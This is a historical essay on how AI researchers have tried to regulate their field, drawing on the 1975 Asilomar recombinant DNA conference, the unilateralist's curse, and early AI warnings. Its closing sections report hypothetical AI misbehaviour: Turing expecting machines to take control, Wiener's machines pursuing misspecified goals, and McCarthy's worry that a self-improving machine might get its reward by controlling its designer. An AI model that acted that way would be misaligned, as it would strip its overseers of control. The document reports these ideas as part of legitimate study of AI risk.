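# How AI researchers have met to discuss and regulate the societal risks of their own field

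## What it means for researchers to regulate themselves

Self-regulation in science means rules or limits that the members of a field set for themselves without a law requiring it. Since 2009, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have repeatedly tried to regulate themselves by holding invitation-only meetings, appointing panels to study the long-term effects of their work, signing public statements and writing ethics rules for their conferences. Their concerns have ranged from biased decisions and surveillance to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Many of them have looked back to the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which is made in a laboratory by joining DNA from different organisms.

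Four organisations recur in this history. AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is a nonprofit learned society founded in 1979. IJCAI, the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, has run research conferences since 1969, every two years at first and every year since 2016. ACM, the Association for Computing Machinery, covers all of computing and has more than 100,000 members. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is a yearly meeting on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Its submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

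None of the four decides who may work in AI.

### A field without a licence

In medicine, a regulator decides who can practise. A doctor in the United Kingdom has to pass exams at a medical school that meets the standards of the General Medical Council (GMC), and then join the council's register. Falsely claiming to be on the register is a crime. Part I of the Medical Act 1983 provides for the council's investigation committee and tribunals, so the profession's discipline has the force of law. According to the GMC's *Our sanctions for doctors*, a tribunal can restrict, suspend or revoke a doctor's registration, and the council publishes every action it takes.

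Unlike doctors, AI researchers need no licence, sit no entry exam and have no patients whose interests come first. A researcher expelled from every learned society in the field could start work at an AI company the next day.

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019), an influential paper by an ethicist at the University of Oxford, examines how much this difference matters. At least 84 public and private initiatives had by then published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers had noticed that these were converging on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice). Mittelstadt argued that this apparently encouraging resemblance was misleading, because the principles work in medicine thanks to conditions that AI lacks.

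Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they owe the patient a fiduciary duty, which means putting the patient's interests ahead of their own. Developers in a company owe their main duty to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to specific new rules, while AI developers come from many disciplines with no common tradition. Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and policies for turning a principle into a decision about a particular case. AI developers mostly have only the principle, and two people who both endorse "fairness" may want incompatible things from the same system. Medicine also has malpractice law and licensing boards to deal with those who break the rules.

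That last difference bears most directly on self-regulation, and Mittelstadt cited some evidence on it. One study found that ACM's code of ethics had little effect on the day-to-day decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of codes across professions found that simply having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

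The comparison makes medicine look slightly better than it is. Mittelstadt concedes that its standards have not entirely prevented negligence or abuse, and the reforms generally came after the harm. Medicine is also not purely self-regulating in the sense used here, since it is backed by statute. Mittelstadt's remedies include a licence for developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police. That would bring AI closer to medicine by making the field less self-regulating.

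### What each tool can enforce

A research field without licences still has ways to act. Six of them come up again and again.

| Tool | What it is | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | Researchers gather to discuss a risk, often by invitation | Nothing beyond the room, although the organisers control the guest list and the agenda |
| Expert panel | A society or other body appoints a small group to study a question and report | Nothing; the report is advice |
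| Open letter | A public statement that gathers signatures and binds nobody | Nothing, apart from embarrassment for signatories who act against it |
| Moratorium | An agreed temporary halt to a stated kind of research | Nothing by itself; it lasts as long as every capable group keeps to it, unless a funder or government adds a penalty |
| Code of conduct | Written standards for the members of a society | Penalties within the society, up to expulsion |
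| Publication rule | Conditions that a conference or journal sets for papers | Refusal of the paper |

Only the code and the publication rule carry their own penalties. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues point out in *Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making* that professional associations have long used codes to persuade the public that they deserve to regulate themselves. That claim depends on having some way to deter misconduct.

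Mittelstadt wrote that ACM and the IEEE, the engineers' society, had no formal power beyond expulsion. A 2022 version of ACM's written procedure gives it somewhat more power than that. ACM can send a letter of admonishment, bar a member from its conferences for a time, or prohibit the member from publishing in some or all of its publications. A publication ban could hurt a university researcher, whose career depends on papers, but it would matter much less to an engineer at a company. After a full hearing, three-quarters of all the members of ACM's Council must vote for a penalty. ACM keeps the proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can, though it may announce the result to its members. Some people in the field think it should disclose more, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine.

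Publication rules reach more people, since anyone who wants to present at a major conference has to accept them. NeurIPS may refuse work that violates its code of ethics, and does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. The conference's call for ethics reviewers in NeurIPS (2026) describes the ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process" and reserves rejection for rare, gross violations. In past cases, authors could revise and resubmit after a rejection. *Peer-review Ethics*, the policy of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, also lets the organisers penalise violators by giving their names to other conferences and journals that ask for them.

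All of this happens after the research is done and someone wants to publish it, so the rule doesn't apply to a company that builds a system without submitting a paper.

### Why act together at all

Because these tools are so weak, a researcher who thinks a project is dangerous might prefer not to work on it. Doing only that has two problems.

One difficulty is competition. A group that holds back alone loses ground to rivals who publish first, hire the best people or sell the product, and the dangerous project goes ahead anyway. Science rewards priority with honours and prizes, and companies face similar pressure. Ethics "has a cost", as Mittelstadt puts it, and a developer who bears it alone is at a disadvantage. An agreement that everyone will hold back removes this disadvantage, but each member has to trust the others to keep it.

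The other problem would remain even if nobody cared about winning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, by the Oxford researchers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), imagines a number of groups, each able to carry out some project alone and each concerned only for the common good. Each group estimates the project's value with some random error, and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If the project is in fact harmful, most groups will see this, but the harm happens if even one group makes a large enough error in the optimistic direction. The more groups there are, the more likely such an error becomes. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic group's estimate, even though the average estimate may be sound. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

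The risk builds up fast if, for example, 20 groups could each run a dangerous experiment and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe.

- The chance that any one group gets it right and holds back is 95%, or 0.95.
- If the groups' errors are independent, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 0.95^20, which is about 0.36.
- The chance that at least one group goes ahead is therefore 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

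If N groups each err independently with probability p, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At an error rate of 5%, that chance is about 23% for five groups and 92% for fifty. For 20 groups together to be as safe as one group with that error rate, each could err only about once in 400 such decisions, an accuracy that is hard to imagine any field reaching when it judges new risks.

The curse works against restraint in a second way. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it also applies when one party can spoil a plan that needs everyone, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify. A moratorium is often a plan of that kind. If 20 groups must all agree to a worthwhile halt and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the halt fails about 64% of the time.

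This calculation depends heavily on the groups' judgements being independent. Researchers in one field read the same papers and often trained in the same few departments. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, acknowledges in a note that real agents are likely to hold information that is not independent. If all 20 groups always reach the same verdict, there is in effect only one judgement, and the chance of a mistake drops from 64% to 5%. If they form four independent clusters of five, and the groups within each cluster always agree, the chance is about 19%.

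Correlation between groups' judgements makes a lone reckless group less likely, but it also makes consultation much less useful. Suppose the 20 groups agree to be bound by a majority vote. If their errors are independent, the chance that 11 or more are wrong is less than one in a billion. If their judgements are identical, the vote is wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single group, and no group dissents when it is wrong. A shared bias is worse still. If commercial hopes push every group's error rate from 5% to 10%, and their remaining errors are independent, the chance that at least one proceeds rises to about 88%.

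Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Groups can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, which is roughly the purpose of a meeting. Each group can become more cautious, because a group about to act alone is probably the one that has made a mistake. Or groups can let a collective procedure decide, even when they disagree with the outcome. Their example of this last approach is the halt that American biologists agreed to in 1974, which lasted until the Asilomar conference the following year.

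*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers how cautious careful individuals would be without any agreement. In its example, 15 people are each deciding whether to publish something risky, and each person's private impression is right 75% of the time. Someone with a favourable impression should publish only about 15% of the time, because their choice matters only if everyone else has stayed silent, and that silence is evidence against publishing. The post concludes that this restraint keeps harmful publication from becoming inevitable as the group grows, but that a majority vote would reduce mistakes much faster. The reasoning is also sophisticated, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage it.

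A more basic objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. The 2013 version of the paper discussed Galileo, who on a strict reading of the principle should have deferred to the Church. The 2016 version acknowledges that mavericks are responsible for much of what people now regard as progress. Another LessWrong post, *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, goes further and argues that the benefits of unilateral action far outweigh the harms in most areas, so a general rule of conformity would only slow things down.

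Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers what seems the most useful way to sort the cases. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because a long series of later tests exists to catch the problem. The curse matters most where there are no such later checks. Armstrong names three such areas: small chances of extreme harm, activities that governments barely regulate, and new technologies. Future AI, in Armstrong's view, belongs to all three. On this account, researchers have the strongest reason to act together while outside checks are still missing and they have only their own weak tools.

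### Four questions to ask of every meeting

The rest of this history is largely a series of meetings and their results. Four questions help in judging each of them.

- Whom did the organisers invite? Twenty people who think alike add little to the judgement of one. Bostrom and colleagues also note that a vote among only those able to carry out a project leaves out the people it would affect, along with anyone who thought it a bad idea early on and so never developed the ability.
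- What did they leave off the agenda? Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, observes that debates about technology ethics tend to be about how to build a system better, and much less about whether to build it or who should decide.
- Who could enforce the result? It may be a funder, an employer, a journal or a government. Often it is nobody.
- What changed afterwards? Green proposes judging ethics efforts by their effects in practice. For a meeting, that means looking for work that people stopped, delayed or did differently, and asking whether they would have done so anyway.

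## The biologists' moratorium and the 1975 Asilomar conference

The halt that Bostrom and colleagues cite as an example of collective restraint grew out of an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned in 1971. Berg hoped to use simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus, to carry foreign genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz was to test whether SV40 genes would also multiply inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that genetics laboratories used routinely. The experiment was potentially dangerous because SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and *E. coli* lives in the human gut.

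Mertz described the plan that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. The instructor, microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), quotes Pollack calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Pollack feared that one of the viruses then in use might cause cancer in people. A great many people had already been exposed to SV40 through polio vaccines, because manufacturers grew the vaccine virus in monkey kidney cells and some lots were contaminated with SV40.

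Berg was annoyed, but he asked other scientists for their opinions and that autumn decided to postpone the step. The group joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in 1972 but did not put the product into living E. coli. Pollack later admitted that he would probably have explained the danger away if the work had been his own, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley.

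### From a phone call to a public letter

Berg also asked Pollack to help organise a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists, nearly all of them American, met at the Asilomar conference centre on 22–24 January 1973, without the press. They found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in humans, and outlined safety precautions for people working with the viruses. Fredrickson notes that the published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

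Within months the technique became far easier. Berg's method had required a long list of enzymes and the skill to use them. In 1972, researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, and that these ends will join to those of any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Berg later said that the procedure could now be a high school experiment.

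In June 1973, Herbert Boyer, whose San Francisco laboratory had isolated the enzyme, described what it could do at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire. Someone in the audience called out that they could now combine any DNA. That afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The chairs found about half an hour on the last morning, after many people had left. Those who remained voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a study committee, and by a smaller majority to make the request public.

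*Science* printed the letter in September. In another version, Singer and Soll (1973) described certain hybrid molecules as "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public". In the published version they wrote only that some might be hazardous, and added that the experiments might also advance knowledge and improve health. The academy set up a committee and, at Singer's suggestion, asked Berg to lead it.

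### The moratorium of July 1974

Berg and six colleagues met for a day in April 1974 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Some of them felt that asking for a halt would infringe scientists' right to choose their own experiments. Norton Zinder, one of the seven, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the work. Four more researchers then signed the call for a halt, including Boyer and Stanley N. Cohen of Stanford, who had developed the new technique together.

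Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another) that would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

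The committee asked researchers only to "carefully weigh" a much larger class of work, which joined animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Its members had disagreed about how dangerous this work was, and Grace found that they kept the list of deferred experiments short partly so that others would accept it. The committee also asked the NIH director to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. It acknowledged that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

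According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it. Compliance was voluntary in the United States. In Britain, the Medical Research Council, the main public funder, in effect banned the listed experiments after a smallpox virus escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people. Peterson's (2010) teaching case study, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, mentions a company that shipped its enzymes to Singer's laboratory with a printed notice forbidding buyers to use them for the deferred work.

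The claim that everyone complied calls for a little caution, because the signatories arranged no inspections and Grace relies mainly on Berg's own later account. But no one seems to have identified a violation. Conditions also favoured compliance, since the field was small, the halt covered only part of it, and researchers knew that a meeting to reconsider it was a few months away.

### Four days at Asilomar

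The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. The academy sponsored it, with money from the National Cancer Institute and the National Science Foundation. The organisers were Berg, Singer, David Baltimore of MIT, Richard Roblin of Harvard, and Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England.

Accounts differ on how many people came. Time's *Doomsday* gives 134 scientists and 18 reporters, Peterson gives 153 participants, and several histories mention 16 journalists. The best figures are probably those the organisers gave the academy. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar institutions abroad, and 21 from the news media.

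Berg drew up the final guest list from suggestions by the organisers and the heads of the working groups. Nearly everyone on it did this kind of research, planned to, or had expertise in its hazards. Companies including Merck and General Electric sent scientists. The organisers made some effort to include critics, and invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the radical group Science for the People. Beckwith couldn't come and proposed a younger member instead, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior people. Berg and Baltimore believed they had also invited Jonathan King, an outspoken biologist at MIT, but King said he never received an invitation.

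Reporters had to agree to file no stories until the meeting was over, and Peterson adds that they had to stay to the end. This gave participants some room to change their minds and meant that the journalists heard the whole argument before writing about it.

Baltimore opened the first session by ruling out discussion of using the technique to alter human genes or make weapons. He also warned the audience that if they failed to agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

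The organisers had appointed three working groups to write proposals beforehand, and the groups came back with quite different answers:

- Richard Novick's group on plasmids sorted experiments into six classes by hazard, and wanted a ban on the sixth.
- Aaron Shatkin's group on animal viruses had misunderstood the timetable and wrote its draft on the night before the conference. It proposed to apply the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for tumour viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis of NIH, dissented and asked for more data before any of the work went ahead.
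- Donald Brown's group dealt with DNA from animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. It largely borrowed the plasmid group's classes.

Technical talks took up most of the first three days. Berg thought they were essential, because a meeting about risk alone would have bored scientists and kept many of them away. Many participants also knew little about infection. They had trained as biochemists and were used to sucking cultures into glass pipettes by mouth or pouring them down the sink, which horrified colleagues who had worked with dangerous microbes.

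### The lawyers' evening and the vote

By Wednesday, the third day, Berg could see no consensus. The National Academy of Sciences' programme, *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), lists three lawyers as speakers that evening. Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband, talked about researchers' responsibilities and how to balance risks and benefits. Alexander Capron discussed how to turn guidelines into lasting institutions. The talk people remembered was by Roger Dworkin, a law professor at Indiana University who had written to Berg asking to speak.

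Dworkin explained that if recombinant DNA injured someone, the victim could sue the scientists and their universities. Laboratories were also workplaces, so the Department of Labor could regulate them under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Berg recalled that some scientists "blanched". People who had been inclined to carry on as before now saw that doing nothing could ruin them, and Berg believed the session changed the meeting's outcome quite dramatically.

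The Asilomar Conference Organizing Committee wrote its five-page *Provisional Statement of the Conference Proceedings* (1975) that night, and the participants had one morning to discuss it. The organisers did not want a vote because they expected to lose. They planned to present the text as their own report to the academy, which was all the academy had asked for. Other participants insisted on voting, and Brenner, although one of the organisers, called for a show of hands.

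Participants debated the draft section by section, amended it and passed it by large majorities, a result that surprised the committee. One observer never saw more than five or six hands raised in opposition.

At the end of the conference, the organisers asked for authority to rewrite the statement after the meeting. Cohen voted no, objecting that they would be claiming the conference's consensus for a text nobody had yet seen. He remembered only two others voting no, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, and Joshua Lederberg, a pioneer of bacterial genetics. The historian who recorded this put a question mark after Lederberg's name, so Lederberg's vote is uncertain. Watson and Cohen had both signed the 1974 letter, but Watson had since turned against any regulation of the work.

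The lopsided vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Cohen described a mood of "almost religious fervor" in which people were afraid to speak their minds, and Boyer called the week a nightmare. Dissenting would not have been easy in a public show of hands, in front of the field's leading figures, the morning after a lecture on lawsuits. Some participants also complained that the final text differed from what they had voted for. The participants never discussed the draft's section on monitoring compliance. Berg and colleagues left it out of the published statement and gave the academy a separate outline.

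### Matching containment to risk

Agreement became possible once participants considered types of experiment separately instead of debating whether to allow or forbid all recombinant DNA work. Berg later said the decisive suggestion was to estimate the risk of each type of experiment and set precautions to match. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) stated the principles that containment should be an essential part of an experiment's design and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

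Containment could be physical or biological. Physical containment meant equipment and procedures that kept microbes in the room. Biological containment, largely Brenner's contribution, meant breeding bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory and carrying the foreign DNA on plasmids or viruses that could grow only in those bacteria.

The statement combined the two kinds in four levels, each of which added to the one before.

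| Level | Physical precautions | Bacteria and DNA carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating, drinking or smoking | No special requirement |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces a fine spray | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
| Moderate | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure kept lower than outside | Only ones with a clearly weakened ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
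| High | Airlocks, changes of clothing, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Only ones that have passed rigorous tests and whose growth researchers can confine to the laboratory |

A researcher in 1975 might have wanted to cut up mouse DNA and copy random pieces of it in E. coli. The organisers considered this kind of experiment the hardest to assess, because nobody could know in advance what a random piece contained.

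1. The DNA of warm-blooded animals is more likely than other DNA to contain hidden viral genes that could cause disease in humans. The experiment therefore needed moderate containment, and only weakened bacteria and carriers would do. These were still under development, so in practice the researcher had to wait.
2. The pieces had to stay under those conditions until the researcher had fully characterised them.
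3. A piece that had been purified, had a known function and looked non-toxic could then move to low containment, with ordinary carriers.
4. A piece that held the gene for a toxin would fall into a separate group of experiments that nobody should do yet, at any level of containment. This group also included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

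Random pieces of frog DNA could start at low containment with the safest system then available, because frogs are cold-blooded.

The scheme's great advantage was that its rules could change with the evidence. The organisers wanted precautions to be strictest at the beginning, and recommended yearly workshops to reassess them. The obvious weakness was that every step depended on an estimate of risk, and Berg and colleagues admitted that the first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive". The mouse rule, for example, rested on a plausible guess about hidden viruses. Little was known about whether laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them.

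### From recommendations to funding rules

The statement was not binding, but NIH, which funded most of the research, gave it force. The advisory committee that the 1974 signatories had requested first met on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference ended, and began turning the recommendations into detailed rules.

This took 16 months. Many scientists thought that the committee's summer 1975 draft watered down what they had agreed at Asilomar. Berg protested, and 48 biologists at a Cold Spring Harbor workshop signed a joint letter. The committee tightened the rules in December. Fredrickson, who had become NIH director in July, then put them before a second committee that included a federal judge, two ethicists and two college students, and invited comments from groups such as Friends of the Earth. By then a colleague was warning that the scientists were "close to mutiny". NIH issued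 the guidelines in June 1976, and experiments resumed after that, by Peterson's account.

NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone, so it made compliance with its guidelines a condition of its grants and relied on committees at each university to check it. Companies that took no NIH money were free to ignore the guidelines, and in a letter that March, Singer (1977) urged that the guidelines cover all such research, including in private industry. Baltimore later said that industry obeyed every recommendation anyway, which Grace attributes to social pressure and companies' own incentives to be careful. Peterson's account suggests that companies also had a regulatory reason to comply. On instructions from the health secretary, the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would approve a product made with recombinant DNA only if the company had followed the NIH guidelines.

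Meanwhile the argument had moved outside the profession. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, the city council temporarily banned the research and appointed a review board mostly of residents with no scientific training. After long public hearings, the city adopted an ordinance that allowed the work with extra containment requirements and health monitoring. Other cities also passed ordinances, most of which added to the NIH rules. The Cambridge board suggests that the public could have handled the question, because its members studied a technical dispute for months and reached a moderate answer.

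Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none passed. Peterson attributes this partly to disagreement in Congress and partly to lobbying by scientists who wanted to keep the subject within NIH. Berg gave more weight to money and thought interest in a ban faded once people saw the commercial prospects.

The evidence also changed. Scientists at further safety workshops in 1977 and 1978 generally concluded that the feared super-pathogens would not appear, and no laboratory reported an escape. NIH moved whole classes of experiment into lower categories and revised the guidelines nearly 30 times in their first few decades. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

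### Were the risks real, and did the conference help?

Grace's study separates several questions that people tend to run together when they call Asilomar 1975 a success.

The danger almost certainly did not exist. Hundreds of millions of experiments have produced no documented harm to public health. Biologists also learned that microbes pick up foreign DNA in nature all the time, so the laboratory hybrids were less novel than they had seemed.

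It is harder to say whether the scientists should have known this in 1975. Some of Berg's colleagues later thought they should have. Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist, had argued in 1974 that natural selection would already have spread such hybrids if they had any advantage. Berg conceded that the organisers overestimated the risks, but maintained that they had no data and were right to be prudent. Most committee members had privately thought the risk was small, though none would say it was zero. Grace calls the matter ambiguous and leans slightly towards the scientists who acted. That seems fair, because even a small chance of spreading cancer genes through the human gut could justify a short delay, whether or not the danger proved real.

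A more useful test is whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace thinks they would have helped somewhat, but that how much depends on the size of the harm. In Grace's example, dangerous organisms escape about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. That would remove half the problem if the organism caused a mild stomach ache, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape would devastate civilisation.

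Biological containment was also weaker than its designers believed. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, and colleagues later grew supposedly disabled strains with broken-open cells of ordinary E. coli, and the strains survived by feeding on the cells' contents.

Grace is unsure whether the same people would have stopped a large part of their field if it had looked truly dangerous. They had already held back a few kinds of experiment. But everyone in the room had a career at stake, and Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. A minority held that nobody should ever restrict research.

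The conference also forced newcomers to learn how to handle microbes safely, which would have been worth doing even without recombinant DNA. Berg and Church both count this among its main benefits. According to Berg, the conference won scientists a good deal of public trust as well. Baltimore thought that worry about engineered weapons probably drew attention away from natural pathogens, which would still make better weapons. Grace counts avoiding government regulation as a gain for the scientists but leaves open whether anyone else gained.

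### What the organisers left out

Critics start from that open question. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a social history of the controversy in 1982, complained that the organisers looked only at the hazards of experiments that scientists already wanted to do. This left out commercial uses and deliberate misuse. Most of the people who might have raised those issues were also absent, since few experts in public health or the environment were at Asilomar.

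The exclusion of weapons looks especially serious in hindsight. The accidents that the conference prepared for never came, but after the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer microbes. Baltimore had excluded such uses from discussion on the first morning. The plasmid working group wrote at the time that military applications were perhaps the greatest danger and called for a treaty to forbid them. When biologists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025, they put weapons on the agenda.

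Susan Wright, a historian of science, argued that the narrow agenda also determined who was qualified to speak. Molecular biologists have no special authority on whether to alter human genes or who should control a powerful technology. They became the natural people to consult once the organisers had turned these questions into one about how to keep bacteria inside a laboratory. The science-policy scholars Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff have made a similar objection to Asilomar's later reputation as a model. They argue that this reputation encourages the idea that scientists should decide which risks are worth discussing, and that law and the public should wait to respond.

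There is good evidence that scientists wanted to protect their autonomy. Brenner repeatedly warned the conference that the government would step in if they did nothing. In 1976 Singer wrote, "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation." Boyer, who didn't much support regulation himself, thought that trying to keep the government out looked self-serving. Krimsky suspected that the organisers refused to publish a working group's disagreement at length because signs of division might have invited outsiders to take over. Some participants also had money at stake. Stanford was seeking a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique while the moratorium was in force, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, which would exploit the technique.

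None of this shows that the safety rules were insincere or badly designed. A wish to avoid legislation can push scientists towards strict rules, and it seems to have done so at Asilomar. More damagingly, it also gave the scientists there a reason to appear more united, and more in control of the risks, than they were.

Berg and Singer answered the critics in 1995. They wrote that they had deliberately left out the wider questions because they had only a few days, and because genetic engineering of humans was speculative and far off, while people were already planning the hazardous experiments. Baltimore said the organisers knew about the moral issues but felt unqualified to settle them for everyone else. They also thought they had no control over germ warfare, though Baltimore wrote to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency after the conference to ask whether the existing treaty on biological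 weapons covered recombinant DNA.

The defenders' best argument is that a broader meeting would probably have agreed on nothing. The participants barely had time to reach a decision on laboratory safety. If they had also debated eugenics and the Cold War, the moratorium might well have collapsed without any rules to replace it. Berg and Baltimore both say that the conference worked because they kept it to scientific questions, and that the format does not suit disputes about values, such as the one over stem-cell research. The critics could accept nearly all of this and still disagree about whether recombinant DNA was ever a purely scientific question, or became one only because the organisers had excluded the other issues.

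## Concerns raised inside the AI field before 2008

Computing researchers began warning about intelligent machines when hardly any existed, more than twenty years before the 1975 Asilomar conference. They reasoned from what they thought machines would eventually be able to do and, unlike the biologists at Asilomar, had no particular experiment to stop.

Turing (1951) argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human powers, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines "to take control" at some stage.

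In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at MIT, rejected the idea that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. Checkers programs could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. A fast machine might also finish its task before anyone understood what it was doing and knew to turn it off. Wiener argued that people therefore had to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory that ruins its owner by maximising production, and a military machine, trained on war games, that wins on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

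I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

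Good also wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early, so he was not calling for caution. He expected it soon. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that in 1962 Good guessed it would arrive in 1978, and that by 1970 his estimate had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years.

Of the three, Wiener said the most about how scientists should behave. He wanted them to use their full imagination to work out where new powers might lead. In an autobiography quoted by IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he said he had decided to move from "the greatest secrecy" about his work to the greatest publicity about its dangers. This was a personal decision, and his 1960 article proposed no committee or common rule.

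### The 1972 meeting on Lake Como

AI researchers tried to discuss the societal risks of their field as a group in June 1972, at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in Italy. Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, organised the meeting, and the Rockefeller Foundation hosted it. In *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, Powell (2023) reconstructed the meeting from the archives.

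Michie's first title was "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". By the time the group met, "responsibility" had become "implications" and the agenda included benefits as well as threats. Powell suggests that money was part of the reason. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, was finishing a government-backed review of British AI research that criticised Michie's work in particular, so Michie had reason to show that the field was useful.

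The ten official participants came from universities and from companies including IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi Electric. Only Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor", had no background in the field. The villa's director, William Olson, thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was also there, but Olson counted her among the "non-conferees" and the written outline of the discussions left her out.

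That outline, by Cordell Green of Stanford, listed risks that still sound current:

- People might lose freedom as machines took over decisions, or lose control of systems too complex to understand.
- Automated networks that ran cities might disregard human values.
- "Political megalomaniacs" might use the technology, and democratic governments might use it to detect, persuade and coerce their citizens.
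- Countries might enter "cut-throat competition" in machine intelligence.

The group also discussed remedies, such as state monitoring of access to large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs. But the statement they all signed recommended no action. It acknowledged that computing was already having important social consequences, and concluded that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

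Before the meeting, John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", had told Michie that human-level AI might be five years away or five hundred, and that policy could wait until researchers knew enough to build such AI. He thought an intelligent machine could then help them work out the consequences of different policies. McCarthy did see one serious danger. If a designer rewarded a self-improving machine by pressing a button, the machine might get its reward more easily by controlling the designer than by pleasing him. But he thought existing work of this kind was too primitive to be dangerous.

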